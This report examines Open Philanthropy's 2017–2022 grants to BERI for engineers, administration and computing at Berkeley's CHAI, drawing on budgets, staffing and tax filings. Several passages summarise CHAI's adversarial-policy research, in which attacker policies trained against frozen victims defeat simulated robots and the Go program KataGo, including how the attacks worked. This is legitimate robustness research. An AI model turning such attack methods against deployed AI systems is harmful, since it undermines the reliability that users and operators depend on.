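# Open Philanthropy's renewed grants to BERI for CHAI collaboration, 2019 to 2022

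## Why the center at Berkeley got help from an outside nonprofit

Between January 2019 and February 2022, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $2,081,160 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that hires staff and buys services for university researchers. The grants were for BERI's work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. The two 2019 grants paid mainly for machine learning engineers and general support. The 2022 grant paid for a part-time administrator and a compute cluster, a group of linked computers that researchers share to run experiments.

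All three grants renewed an arrangement that began in July 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 to BERI for its core staff and its work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy's public pages on these grants are only a few sentences each, so most of what outsiders can know about the reasoning behind the arrangement comes from BERI's much longer proposal for the 2017 grant.

### The three organizations

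Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a group that recommends charities to donors. Karnofsky (2017) recounted in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that GiveWell opened a more speculative research arm in 2011 and partnered with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind the foundation Good Ventures. The arm became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and a separate company on June 1, 2017, weeks before the first BERI grant. The company employs staff but does not make grants directly, so its pages list grants it "recommended". Another body, most commonly Good Ventures, pays for them. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, Good Ventures has no employees of its own and relies on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. Tuna and Moskovitz also sit on the company's board. Judging from this structure, a recommendation is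 probably close to a decision. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* listing for January 2019, a $250,000 grant for engineers, repeats Open Philanthropy's reasoning without adding any. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, a change it described as part of a plan to work with more donors besides Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

CHAI was launched in 2016 with a grant from Open Philanthropy to the university. Its director is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The center studies how to keep AI systems under human control as they approach or exceed human ability. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) uses the term "standard model" for the approach to AI in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume that the objective is complete and correct. CHAI's alternative is a machine that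 aims to satisfy people's preferences, is uncertain what they are, and treats human behavior as evidence about them. Much of the work is mathematical. For example, researchers model a person and a machine as players in an "assistance game", with a shared goal that the machine does not fully know, and show that under some conditions the machine will let the person switch it off.

By September 2020 the center had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, with branches at Michigan and Cornell. Russell put its staff at five. Most of its support came as gifts from organizations and individuals.

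Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked on AI safety, founded BERI, which incorporated in February 2017. Its stated mission was to improve civilization's long-term prospects "for survival and flourishing". It gave administrative, logistical and technical help, and occasionally money, to people working on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. At first it worked only on AI safety, because its leaders had experience in that field. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry, Sawyer Bernath has run BERI since 2020, and by July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy.

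### Critch's two roles

Critch had roles at both BERI and CHAI. He had taken leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, to help launch them, and MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported that he had accepted a position as CHAI's first research scientist. On his website, Critch says he worked at CHAI full-time from 2017 to 2021 and about a day a week from 2022, and he lists himself as BERI's founder and volunteer president. The sources differ slightly on when he started at CHAI, but on either date he was working there when Open Philanthropy recommended each of the three renewals.

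The staffs overlapped as well. CHAI's *Our People* page lists an executive assistant to Russell who works on the center's staff but is employed by BERI.

A founder who worked among the researchers could see what they lacked, but his position also meant that BERI did not have an outsider's view of which CHAI tasks deserved money. In 2017 BERI's executive director, in consultation with its advisors, vetted every task for its likely impact and for whether someone else could do it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* identifies that director as Critch. Open Philanthropy did not mention him on its page for the 2017 grant. There is no sign that anyone concealed the connection. BERI told Open Philanthropy in its proposal, without naming the director, that he was a volunteer and also a full-time AI safety researcher.

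### The case for paying a nonprofit

CHAI was part of a large university with its own administrators and hiring procedures, but Open Philanthropy sent money for CHAI's support staff to BERI. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Open Philanthropy's page for the July 2017 grant, reports its "impression" that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services. Open Philanthropy valued BERI to the extent that BERI could supply such services to CHAI, and thought it plausible that other universities would benefit later. It offered no figures and no examples of a purchase that Berkeley had blocked or delayed.

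According to BERI, a small nonprofit could try out several contractors on short projects before committing to any, decide quickly about money and staff time when a request was urgent, and fund things with few restrictions. BERI said it might later help with office snacks, travel bookings, ergonomic desks, grants for visiting researchers, and anything else a company might give its staff to make them more productive.

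An earlier funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, had found the same idea persuasive. In the fund's *March 2017* (2017) report on a $14,838 grant to BERI, its manager described BERI as independent of any university, so that it could help several organizations and move faster than a university would allow. The manager had not seen results, because there were hardly any, and relied partly on knowing Critch personally. BERI still described its role this way when it set out its goals for 2024, saying that it took on work that was difficult or impossible through university administration.

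These statements all come from BERI or from people who had decided to fund it. The two examples in the 2017 proposal are better evidence because people at Berkeley described them, though BERI chose which testimonials to print.

The first concerned CHAI's first conference, which was held on short notice and outside office hours, when the university's staff were not available to set it up. BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston. The conference was probably the workshop that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates to May 5–6, 2017, the second day of which was a Saturday. Gianna Kone, the university administrator who assisted Russell, called the help "extremely helpful" and said of Heston that "she was able to be there when nobody else could be". More generally, Kone said that an outside partner who already knew Berkeley's contacts and policies could help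 when CHAI needed support outside the department staff's working hours.

The second example was CHAI's website. Smitha Milli, who was about to begin a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, had built and maintained it herself. Once BERI lent CHAI a web developer, anyone at the center could email him a request, and he usually finished it the same day, faster than Milli had managed. She wrote that this took "almost no oversight" and left her more attention for AI safety. That attention was valuable to the center. In the same month as the workshop, Milli was first author of a paper on whether robots should always obey people, released with Russell and two other colleagues.

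These examples support the claim that small jobs fell to researchers or to nobody when the university's staff could not take them on in time, and that a nonprofit with cash and a short hiring process could do them. This did not require large sums. The examples do not show that the university was unable to do the work. BERI's developer was filling in while CHAI worked to hire its own contractor through Berkeley, which was possible but slow. The event problem was short notice and weekend hours, which any outside event-planning firm might have solved.

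### What the $403,890 was for

BERI asked for enough money to last a year and a half, and Open Philanthropy recommended the exact amount. The budget had two parts:

- $162,490 for BERI's own core operations; and
- $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI.

About 40 percent of the grant was for running BERI. That is a high share for overhead on the CHAI work, but BERI was only a few months old and had little staff or money. It had a volunteer director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. It had roughly $50,000 available, part of it pledged and part borrowed. The grant's core funding was to pay for a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a contract writer. The deputy mattered because the executive director wanted to spend at most one day a week on BERI and might eventually hand over the job. BERI also expected the core team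 to serve other clients eventually, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

BERI said it asked for 18 months of funding at once because it could not easily recruit good contractors without being able to promise them at least a year of work. It also described a "stretch" budget of a further $245,810, which would have paid for more hours from the same kinds of contractor for CHAI or other researchers. Open Philanthropy's grant did not include this extra amount.

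For the CHAI side, BERI listed six contract roles, roughly in order of priority.

| Priority | Role | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine learning engineer | Releasing CHAI's software as open source, reproducing published results, turning theoretical algorithms into working code, comparing how well algorithms perform |
| 2 | Special projects | Sporadic tasks for a generalist, such as researching design firms |
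| 3 | Event coordinator | Venues, registration and on-site logistics in the Bay Area |
| 4 | LaTeX typesetter | Formatting papers in LaTeX, the typesetting software that most computer scientists use |
| 5 | Python developer | Resolving conflicts between software packages, reviewing code |
| 6 | Illustrator | Graphics for papers and talks |

The list of six roles was not binding. BERI was confident of its totals but planned to move money freely between roles within the CHAI budget, toward whichever seemed most valuable. It could hardly have filled all six for long, since $241,400 over 18 months is about $13,400 a month for everyone, including the people on trial. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended slightly more than the full $241,400 for engineers alone.

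BERI thought one of its advantages over research groups inside universities was that it could easily try people out. New contractors and employees would start on small projects, typically for two months, before BERI offered them work that took a lot of time to explain. BERI expected to try a few people in each role before it found someone "capable, reliable, and communicative" enough, and it budgeted for several trial periods per role. This limits the damage from a bad hire, but researchers spend some time on people who then leave.

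BERI was frank that it had no robust track record and could not easily predict results, since much of its purpose was to respond to needs as they came up. It promised to keep track of four things:

- the requests it received;
- its reasons for accepting or refusing them;
- how satisfied the researchers were, with measures to be agreed with them, such as hours saved or interruptions prevented; and
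- the hours its contractors worked.

BERI would share this information with funders in confidence and would not publish it, so Open Philanthropy may have had much more information when it renewed the grant than outside readers have. Even so, the four items on the list are mostly about effort and goodwill. BERI mainly predicted that its collaborators would feel satisfied and supported, which it considered a useful proxy for success to the extent that it had chosen the right collaborators. None of the items would show whether CHAI's research improved or came out sooner, though the estimates of hours saved would come closest.

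### Why engineers and not doctoral students

CHAI's doctoral students could already program, but BERI argued for hiring someone else because of career incentives. Young academics are rewarded mainly for written research, and many useful programming jobs do not lead to a paper. Getting another group's published algorithm to run again, in a form that colleagues can build on, may take a great deal of work and yield nothing new to publish. So may cleaning up code so that strangers can use it. A contractor who hopes to work in industry has more reason to do these jobs, because employers there value finished products such as a well-made software package.

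CHAI's own priorities fit this account. Russell reported that the center aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics because it wanted its approach to become normal in the field. A student in such a group has strong reasons to put the next paper first. But the center also needs shared code that works, particularly if it wants to find out whether ideas from assistance games succeed outside the mathematics. BERI specifically wanted engineers to work with CHAI on software for AI virtual assistants.

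The argument has limits, because students learn a lot from reproducing other people's results, and a failed reimplementation can become a paper of its own. An engineer also needs direction from someone who understands the research, and providing it uses up some of the time saved. Milli's web developer needed almost no direction, but a website is much easier to hand over than an experiment whose design is still changing.

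By mid-2017, BERI had worked on events and web maintenance. It had no completed work to show in the role it ranked first, and Open Philanthropy wrote only that BERI "may" hire research engineers in the future.

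## The two 2019 grants for machine learning engineers and the work they paid for

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to BERI to hire machine learning research engineers, who write software and run experiments for researchers. The engineers were to work only on BERI's collaboration with CHAI. In November, Open Philanthropy recommended another $705,000 over two years, partly for the same purpose. Research engineers at CHAI co-authored several papers and worked on a software library between 2018 and 2021. It is much harder to establish that BERI employed them, and so that the grants paid for this work.

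### The terms of the grants

BERI had budgeted the 2017 money for 18 months, so it should have been running out about when the January grant arrived. BERI could hire the engineers "temporarily or permanently", which suited its practice of trying people out on short projects first. Open Philanthropy did not publish how many engineers it expected, what they would earn or how long the money should last. For example, $250,000 would pay for two people for a year at $125,000 each, including payroll taxes and benefits.

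Daniel Dewey was the Open Philanthropy staff member who investigated both 2019 grants. The only reason Open Philanthropy gave for the January grant was that, after conversations with "various professors and students", it believed CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. The professors and students were in a good position to know which experiments were delayed for lack of a programmer. But they also had little reason to turn down free help, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether any of them worked outside CHAI. It also did not publish an assessment of what BERI had done with the 2017 money, although BERI had promised to share its records with funders in confidence.

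The November grant was nearly three times as large, but Open Philanthropy gave no reason for it beyond continuing the work. It wrote that the $705,000 would pay for BERI's machine learning researchers for one year and support for CHAI for two. It did not say how much was for each part or what "support for CHAI" covered, and Good Ventures published the same description. If a year of researchers cost about as much as the January grant, $455,000 or so would have been left for other support, roughly $230,000 a year, but the real split could have been quite different.

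In January 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended a separate $150,000 grant for BERI's general support, to help it set up collaborations with new groups. The other help was therefore probably not meant mainly for BERI's own running costs.

Dewey reviewed the descriptions of both 2019 grants but did not write them, and BERI's staff also reviewed them before publication. The descriptions are reliable for the grants' amounts and purposes, but they are not an independent assessment of BERI.

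### Who the engineers were

*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists three staff members who had left or were leaving. Two were research engineers: Steven Wang, who was starting a master's degree at ETH Zurich, and Cody Wild, who was joining Google Research. The third, operations assistant Noor Brody, had become a data engineer at SimpleLab. All three had the sort of job that BERI offered to fill, but Russell did not say who had employed them.

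CHAI lists both engineers as working at the center from 2018 to 2021. Wang had already worked with two CHAI researchers as a Berkeley undergraduate, on predicting what people will do, and had interned at the center. Wild came from industry and had most recently built deep learning models at the security firm Sophos to detect viruses and other malicious files.

Since both started in 2018, the January 2019 grant did not create their positions, though it may have extended them. BERI's 2017 budget included money for a machine learning engineer at CHAI, so BERI could have hired one or both of them with the 2017 grant and kept them on with the 2019 grants. Or the university could have employed them with CHAI's other funds.

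CHAI identifies BERI as the employer of one person, J.P. Gonzales, Russell's executive assistant, who handles travel, events and public relations. The entries for Wild and Wang don't list BERI as their employer, but this is weak evidence that it didn't employ them, because staff biographies vary in what they include. Gonzales's entry has no dates, so it doesn't connect his job to the 2019 grants, but it does show that BERI's help to CHAI has included administration as well as engineering. Open Philanthropy mentioned no research assistants in describing either grant.

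Job titles and headcounts do not show who at CHAI was paid by BERI. In 2024, BERI's deputy director wrote in *BERI is Hiring* that all of BERI's employees and contractors outside its core team worked inside the research groups it supported, so an engineer on BERI's payroll would have looked much like any other member of CHAI. Russell put the center's staff at five in both 2020 and 2022, but did not say whether this included people whom BERI paid.

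Open Philanthropy may not have paid for all of Wild and Wang's time, even if BERI employed both engineers throughout. A year of funding for researchers from November 2019 would have run out around the end of 2020, but the two stayed into 2021. In December 2020, CHAI (2020) announced that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which finances work on humanity's long-term prospects, had given BERI $247,000 for the collaboration, almost exactly the amount of the January 2019 grant.

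### What BERI published about jobs and spending

The fullest public description of the engineers' duties is still the short list of programming tasks that BERI (2017) wrote before it had hired any. BERI also advertised a similar full-time engineering job at a University of Massachusetts Amherst laboratory, where the engineer would write a library of machine learning algorithms with built-in safety constraints. BERI had secured funding for at least one year and would need to raise more to extend the job.

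BERI's public spending figures are too broad to show what CHAI received. According to *BERI seeking new collaborators* (sawyer, 2020), BERI had provided more than $1 million of administrative and operational support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge by May 2020. By then, Open Philanthropy alone had recommended about $1.2 million for BERI's work with CHAI, counting the CHAI part of the 2017 grant. Much of the November grant was probably still unspent, since it was only six months into its two-year term. The comparison is rough because BERI may not have counted engineers as "administrative and operational support".

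The annual reports on BERI's *Transparency* page start in 2020, so none covers the year of the two grants. Accountants reviewed BERI's 2019 financial statements but did not do an audit, which is more thorough. BERI's tax filings include pay data for staff and board members, but US nonprofits generally have to name only their leaders and best-paid staff, so an engineer on a modest salary might not appear.

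The table below lists four CHAI outputs from the grant period that the two engineers worked on. BERI's money may or may not have paid for their share of the work.

| Work | Year | Engineer and place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Policies* | 2019 | Wild, third of six |
| *Clusterability in Neural Networks* | 2021 | Wild, fourth of six |
| *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* | 2021 | Wild, third of twelve; Wang, eighth |
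| The "imitation" software library | 2020 (software), 2022 (paper) | Wang, first of four for the software and fifth of ten for the paper |

Machine learning papers usually list the people who did most of the work early and senior researchers last. Readers can't tell from the order of names who wrote the code, ran the experiments or had the idea.

### Adversarial policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to produce a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what the program observes. By 2019, researchers knew that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. But an attacker usually cannot edit what a robot's sensors record. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at CHAI, and five co-authors, including Wild, asked whether an attacker could make a robot fail just by moving in front of it.

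They used four two-player games between simulated bodies, most of them humanoid. In one, a runner tries to get past a blocker. Another research team had already trained strong players for these games through self-play, in which programs improve by competing against versions of themselves. Gleave and his co-authors used these players as the victims and froze them so they could not keep learning. Then they trained a new opponent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rewarding it for winning.

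Freezing the victim made the problem much simpler, because a two-player game is hard to learn when both sides keep changing, and a victim that never changes is effectively part of the environment. The new opponent could play against the victim as often as necessary and did not need access to the inside of the victim's network.

The new opponents trained for about 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the victims' training. In the blocking game they beat the victims more often than normally trained opponents did, but they had not learned to block. They fell to the floor and moved their limbs seemingly at random, and the runners often toppled over without any contact.

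The team tested the explanation by replacing the attacker's position in the victim's observations with a constant value. The blinded victim did far better against the attacker, although it did worse against normal opponents. This is good evidence that the attacker won by influencing what the victim observed, not by physical force. The attack was less effective between four-legged "ants", whose positions take fewer numbers to describe. Retraining a victim against one attacker protected it from that attacker, but the team could then train a new attacker that succeeded.

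Russell described the result as a serious failure mode in policies that seemed robust under other kinds of tests, and he hoped it would turn the field's attention to worst-case performance. *MIT Technology Review* featured the paper. The experiment was narrow, since all the victims came from one team's simulated games. In 2022, Gleave and other co-authors used the method successfully in a very different setting, to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player.

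Russell did not separate Wild's contribution from the others'. Experiments like these require many long training runs and careful comparisons between them, work an engineer could reasonably take on. Wild had also worked on detecting malicious files, where attackers try to fool the detector.

### Clusters in neural networks

A trained neural network is a large mass of numbers, which might be easier to understand if it were divided into parts that could be studied separately. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* investigates whether trained networks divide in this way. Wild wrote it with Daniel Filan, a doctoral student at CHAI, and four others, including Russell and BERI's founder, Critch. If BERI did employ Wild, Critch was writing papers with an engineer his own organization paid. He would have known her work directly, but that collaboration would also have made him a poor judge of whether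 the money was well spent.

The team treated each network as a graph. Neurons are the points, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the size of the weight connecting them, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. An algorithm sorted the neurons into groups, and the team scored the result with a measure called the normalized cut:

n-cut = sum over all groups of (strength of links leaving the group ÷ total strength of links for neurons in the group)

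Suppose the neurons in a group have links with a total strength of 100, of which 30 comes from links that lead outside the group. That group adds 0.3 to the score. A low score means the neurons are strongly connected within groups and weakly connected between them.

The score means little by itself because a network can divide fairly well by chance, so the team compared trained networks with two kinds of random network. Trained networks were usually more clusterable than networks with fresh random weights, and often, though not always, more clusterable than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions. The second comparison is stricter because it rules out the possibility that the result comes only from the range of weights training produces.

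The team also found ways to encourage clusters during training, which reduced accuracy only slightly in simple layered networks. They hoped that clusters would make networks easier to interpret, but finding them was only a first step, because a group of tightly connected neurons does not necessarily do a job that a person can recognize.

### Software for learning from demonstrations

Both engineers worked on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from examples of someone doing it. This is close to CHAI's main interest, which is getting machines to learn people's preferences from their behavior.

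Demonstrations are expensive to collect. In other areas of machine learning, researchers had reduced the need for expensive data by first training a network to produce useful summaries of images, which is called representation learning. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* tested whether this would also help programs that learn from demonstrations. The team, which included Wild and Wang, broke existing methods into interchangeable parts and tried different combinations on several sets of simulated tasks. One set was MAGICAL, a benchmark that CHAI researchers had built to test whether such programs cope with changed conditions.

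The methods added little to a well-tuned imitation program that trained on slightly altered copies of its images, such as shifted or recolored ones. The finding applies to the methods and tasks in the study, and better methods may have appeared since. It was still useful to researchers deciding what to work on, because a complicated method can look good only by comparison with a badly tuned one. Checking for this takes a lot of programming and may produce an unexciting answer. The team also released documented code so that others could repeat the tests.

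Wang's other recorded project, the "imitation" library, is a collection of ready-made programs for the field. It includes:

- behavioral cloning, which trains a network to predict what the demonstrator would do in each situation;
- DAgger, which also asks the demonstrator what to do in situations that the learner reaches by itself;
- inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out the goal behind the demonstrations; and
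- preference comparison, which learns a goal from people's choices between pairs of behaviors.

Shared code matters more here than in most software because a mistake may make the program learn less well instead of crashing it, and a researcher may then blame the algorithm. In a 2020 workshop paper on diagnostic tests for these methods, Gleave and three other CHAI researchers confirmed that results depend heavily on small implementation details. If each student writes their own version of an older method to compare with a new one, nobody can be sure the comparison is fair.

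The library's developers checked their versions against earlier published results, and by 2022 their automated tests covered 98 percent of the code. Work on the library continued after Wang left, and most of the ten people who wrote the 2022 paper were not among the four credited with the software in 2020.

Of the four projects, the library is closest to the job BERI proposed in 2017, when it argued that doctoral students had too little reason to clean up code and reproduce other people's results. That argument applies less well to the three papers, since doctoral students already have a strong reason to write papers. Students did much of the work even on the library. Two of the four people credited in 2020, Gleave and Sam Toyer, were doctoral students at CHAI.

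## The 2022 grant for a compute cluster

In February 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended its third renewal to BERI, for $1,126,160, more than the two 2019 grants combined. According to Open Philanthropy, BERI would "facilitate the creation of an in-house compute cluster" for CHAI, buy compute resources and hire a part-time system administrator to help manage the cluster. "Compute" means processing power, so "compute resources" could be more hardware or rented time on someone else's machines.

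The earlier renewals had paid largely for engineers. This one was probably mostly for machines, although Open Philanthropy did not publish a budget. Even a part-time administrator paid $75,000 a year for three years would have cost only $225,000, a fifth of the grant. Open Philanthropy also did not say how long the money should last or why CHAI needed a cluster. In January 2019, by contrast, it had mentioned conversations with professors and students. It did not explain why this money should go through BERI, when it had made a five-year grant for CHAI directly to the university in 2021. BERI's earlier argument about flexible spending may also have applied to buying servers, but this is a guess.

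### Owning machines instead of renting them

Training a neural network takes an enormous number of simple calculations. A graphics processor, or GPU, does many of them at once. Research groups can rent GPUs by the hour from a cloud company or buy their own.

Renting requires no large upfront payment, and a group can rent many machines the week before a conference deadline and none the week after. But every experiment adds to the bill. A group that owns a cluster pays most of the cost at the start, and running another experiment on an idle machine costs little more than the electricity. Whether buying is cheaper therefore depends on how much the group uses its machines. A GPU that lasts three years is available for about 26,000 hours. If researchers use it for only a quarter of that time, the hardware costs four times as much per hour of use as it would if they ran it constantly.

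A cluster also has a fixed size, so people have to wait when it is full. Stanford's 40-GPU cluster opened in autumn 2024. According to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*, software schedules each job, and the system automatically stops heavy programs that users start on the login machine. Harvard's Kempner Institute (2024) has a much larger cluster and a written policy on who may use it, what they pay, how they can contribute hardware and how they share time fairly. Both clusters are newer than the one planned for CHAI, but any shared cluster needs some rules like these.

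Someone has to apply the rules and keep the machines working. *Compute Administrator (Berkeley)*, a job advertisement from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, illustrates the daily work, which includes setting up accounts, limiting usage, helping people submit jobs and fixing access problems. A group that owns its hardware must also replace failed parts, update software and keep the shared storage from filling up. If nobody has this job, a researcher who is good with computers usually ends up doing it. BERI had argued since 2017 that it could do this sort of work for researchers, so the administrator fitted its purpose better than the servers did.

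### How much computing one project needed

The attack on the Go program KataGo shows how much computing a CHAI project could use in 2022. Tony Wang, an MIT researcher (not the CHAI engineer Steven Wang), led it with Adam Gleave. Russell was also a co-author and presented the result as CHAI research in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023).

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, much as Gleave's earlier team had done with simulated robots. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until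 shortly before the capture. Amateur players could easily beat both attackers, so neither was good at Go in general.

The team measured its computing in GPU-days (one GPU working for one day) and converted everything to Nvidia V100 GPUs. The table shows the computing used for the first attacker and for three stages in the training of the second. The search figure is roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before each move. At 4,096, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

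| Attacker | V100 GPU-days | Share of KataGo's own training | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-passing trick | 20.4 | 0.13% | 99.9% against KataGo without search |
| Ring of stones, early stage | 749.6 | 4.7% | 64.6% against a search of 4,096 |
| Ring of stones, later stage | 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 94% against a search of 4,096 |
| Ring of stones, final | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 95.7% against a search of 4,096 |

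Training the second attacker took about a hundred times as much computing as training the first, mainly because the team had to run KataGo as well as the attacker in each training game, and KataGo used more computing the more it searched. The team made KataGo search harder as the attacker improved, up to about 131,000 positions per move. As a result, the attacker needed less than 2 percent as many training games as KataGo had, but 14 percent as much computing. The last thousand GPU-days added little to the win rate in the table. The team used them to prepare the attacker for harder opponents, and the finished attacker won 72 percent of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

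In practice, the team used four types of GPU, all newer than the V100, for a total of about 933 GPU-days. Eight A100s, the fastest type it used, would have needed about three months to do the same work. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, has a cluster of 256 A100s for outside researchers, according to its *Compute Cluster*. That cluster could have finished in about three days if nobody else had been using it. These figures cover only the final training run, not the team's many tests and other experiments.

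The work was easy to spread over many machines. Under the project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, users start several programs at once. Some play games on one GPU each and save the results to shared storage, another trains the attacker on those games, and another switches to a stronger opponent when the attacker is ready. More GPUs therefore meant more games per day, until the training program could not keep up.

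There is no evidence that this project used a cluster BERI paid for. Wang and colleagues thanked people for advice on Go, comments and illustrations, but did not name a provider of computing in their acknowledgments. The researchers came from several institutions, including MIT, Berkeley and FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. Gleave was affiliated with both Berkeley and FAR AI. The instructions refer to software stored under the name "humancompatibleai", which is also CHAI's web address, but this does not show which machines the project used.

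According to the paper, Gleave managed the project, did most of the writing, and "helped manage the cluster experiments were run on". A part-time administrator could have taken over managing the cluster.

### The Hofvarpnir cluster

In March 2022, a month after the BERI grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,443,540 over three years to another nonprofit, Hofvarpnir Studios. Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* describes a cluster for Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's lab and also for CHAI's researchers. The two grants totaled about $2.57 million for computing at Berkeley.

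Hofvarpnir built its cluster. In its 2022 tax return, available on the nonprofit data website Siviq, it reported spending over $1.1 million on servers and parts, and said that Steinhardt's lab, CHAI and dozens of independent researchers had used the cluster. It was still supporting CHAI in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Hofvarpnir Studios*. CHAI therefore had access to a new cluster within a year of the BERI grant, regardless of how BERI spent its grant.

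Hofvarpnir had no employees. In 2022 its president, Shauna Kravec, and treasurer, Nova DasSarma, each worked about five hours a week without pay, and a third director, Tom Brown, worked about one. They had the right skills (DasSarma has also led a systems team at the AI company Anthropic), but about eleven volunteer hours a week is not much for a cluster with dozens of users.

The organization's accounts give a rough idea of what it costs to own a cluster of this size.

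| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,443,540 | $85,217 | $1,370,910 |
| 2023 | $59,716 | $471,317 | $959,309 |
| 2024 | $66,500 | $453,562 | $572,247 |

Hofvarpnir's 2022 expenses exclude the servers, which it counted as assets worth $1,185,481. They include $39,160 for colocation (renting space, power and a network connection in a data center) and $31,885 for cloud computing, which Hofvarpnir used in addition to its own cluster.

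Hofvarpnir's expenses rose sharply in 2023. Colocation and maintenance cannot fully explain them, although Cause IQ's description attributes most of the spending to those two things. Hofvarpnir had $185,429 in cash at the end of 2022 and took in about $126,000 over the next two years. It had no debts, so unless it sold equipment, it could not have paid out more than about $312,000 in that time, yet it reported about $925,000 in expenses. Most of the difference is probably depreciation, the accounting cost of equipment losing value as it ages. If so, the servers lost at least half their value on paper in two years, and running them cost at most about $156,000 a year.

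### What became of BERI's cluster

The two grants had the same funder and overlapping users, and Open Philanthropy recommended them a month apart. Its description of each project does not mention the other. The amounts are also easy to confuse, because BERI's whole grant was close to what Hofvarpnir spent on servers.

Hofvarpnir's grant was separate from BERI's, however. Hofvarpnir's 2022 revenue exactly matched its own grant, so BERI cannot have paid it anything that year. In 2023 it earned $54,716 from services. BERI may have been one of the customers, but the entire sum is only about 5 percent of BERI's grant.

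BERI may have bought a separate set of machines for CHAI. It may instead have bought machines in its own name and had Hofvarpnir install or run them, which would fit the word "facilitate" and Hofvarpnir's stated aim of working with safety labs to build GPU clusters. Or it may have spent more of its money on rented computing and an administrator once CHAI could use the Hofvarpnir cluster. This last plan would have made sense because Hofvarpnir had plenty of hardware and hardly any staff, but there is no direct evidence for it.

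BERI and CHAI do not appear to have published the size or location of a cluster bought with this grant, or the name of its administrator. Russell's summary of CHAI's growth in the year to May 2023 lists three postdoctoral researchers, four affiliated faculty and two graduate students, but no cluster. This is only weak evidence that BERI did not build one, since Russell was writing mainly about research and policy.

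Open Philanthropy renewed the Hofvarpnir support in May 2025, this time recommending $2,587,634 over three years to the university itself, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. Steinhardt's lab would buy compute for his students and other Berkeley affiliates to use. By then, Open Philanthropy thought the university could handle a large computing budget. That weakens the case that such purchases needed an outside nonprofit, although Berkeley's procedures may have changed since 2022.

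### The grant for interns

Open Philanthropy next recommended $500,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI, this time funding people again, with research stipends, software and compute for CHAI's interns. Its description of the grant does not include the award date, but the grant came after February 2022 and no later than May 2025, when Open Philanthropy changed the amount.

The new amount was $1,050,000, still over two years. This figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, which reproduces a later version of Open Philanthropy's description. Good Ventures has published only the original figure of $500,000. Neither version gives the number of interns or explains the increase, which could have paid for more interns, higher stipends or more computing for each intern.

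The interns needed a compute budget even though CHAI had been using a shared cluster since 2022. They may have had to wait too long to use the cluster, or needed something it could not provide, such as paid access to a company's language models.

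## Direct grants to the center compared with the grants to BERI

Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $12,155,246 in grants directly to UC Berkeley for CHAI, almost six times the $2,081,160 it recommended for BERI's work with the center. The university's grants were for research and student training, while BERI's were mainly for engineers, services and computing.

### The three grants to the university

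In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI. It explained this grant much more fully than the later ones. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* argues that a center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it, and would let people already committed to the subject spend more time on it. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish the subject within machine learning. It was studying how philanthropists had built new academic fields, and its impression so far was that the successful ones very often funded new centers.

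Russell himself was another reason. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks it cared about, and it considered him a good communicator with a good reputation.

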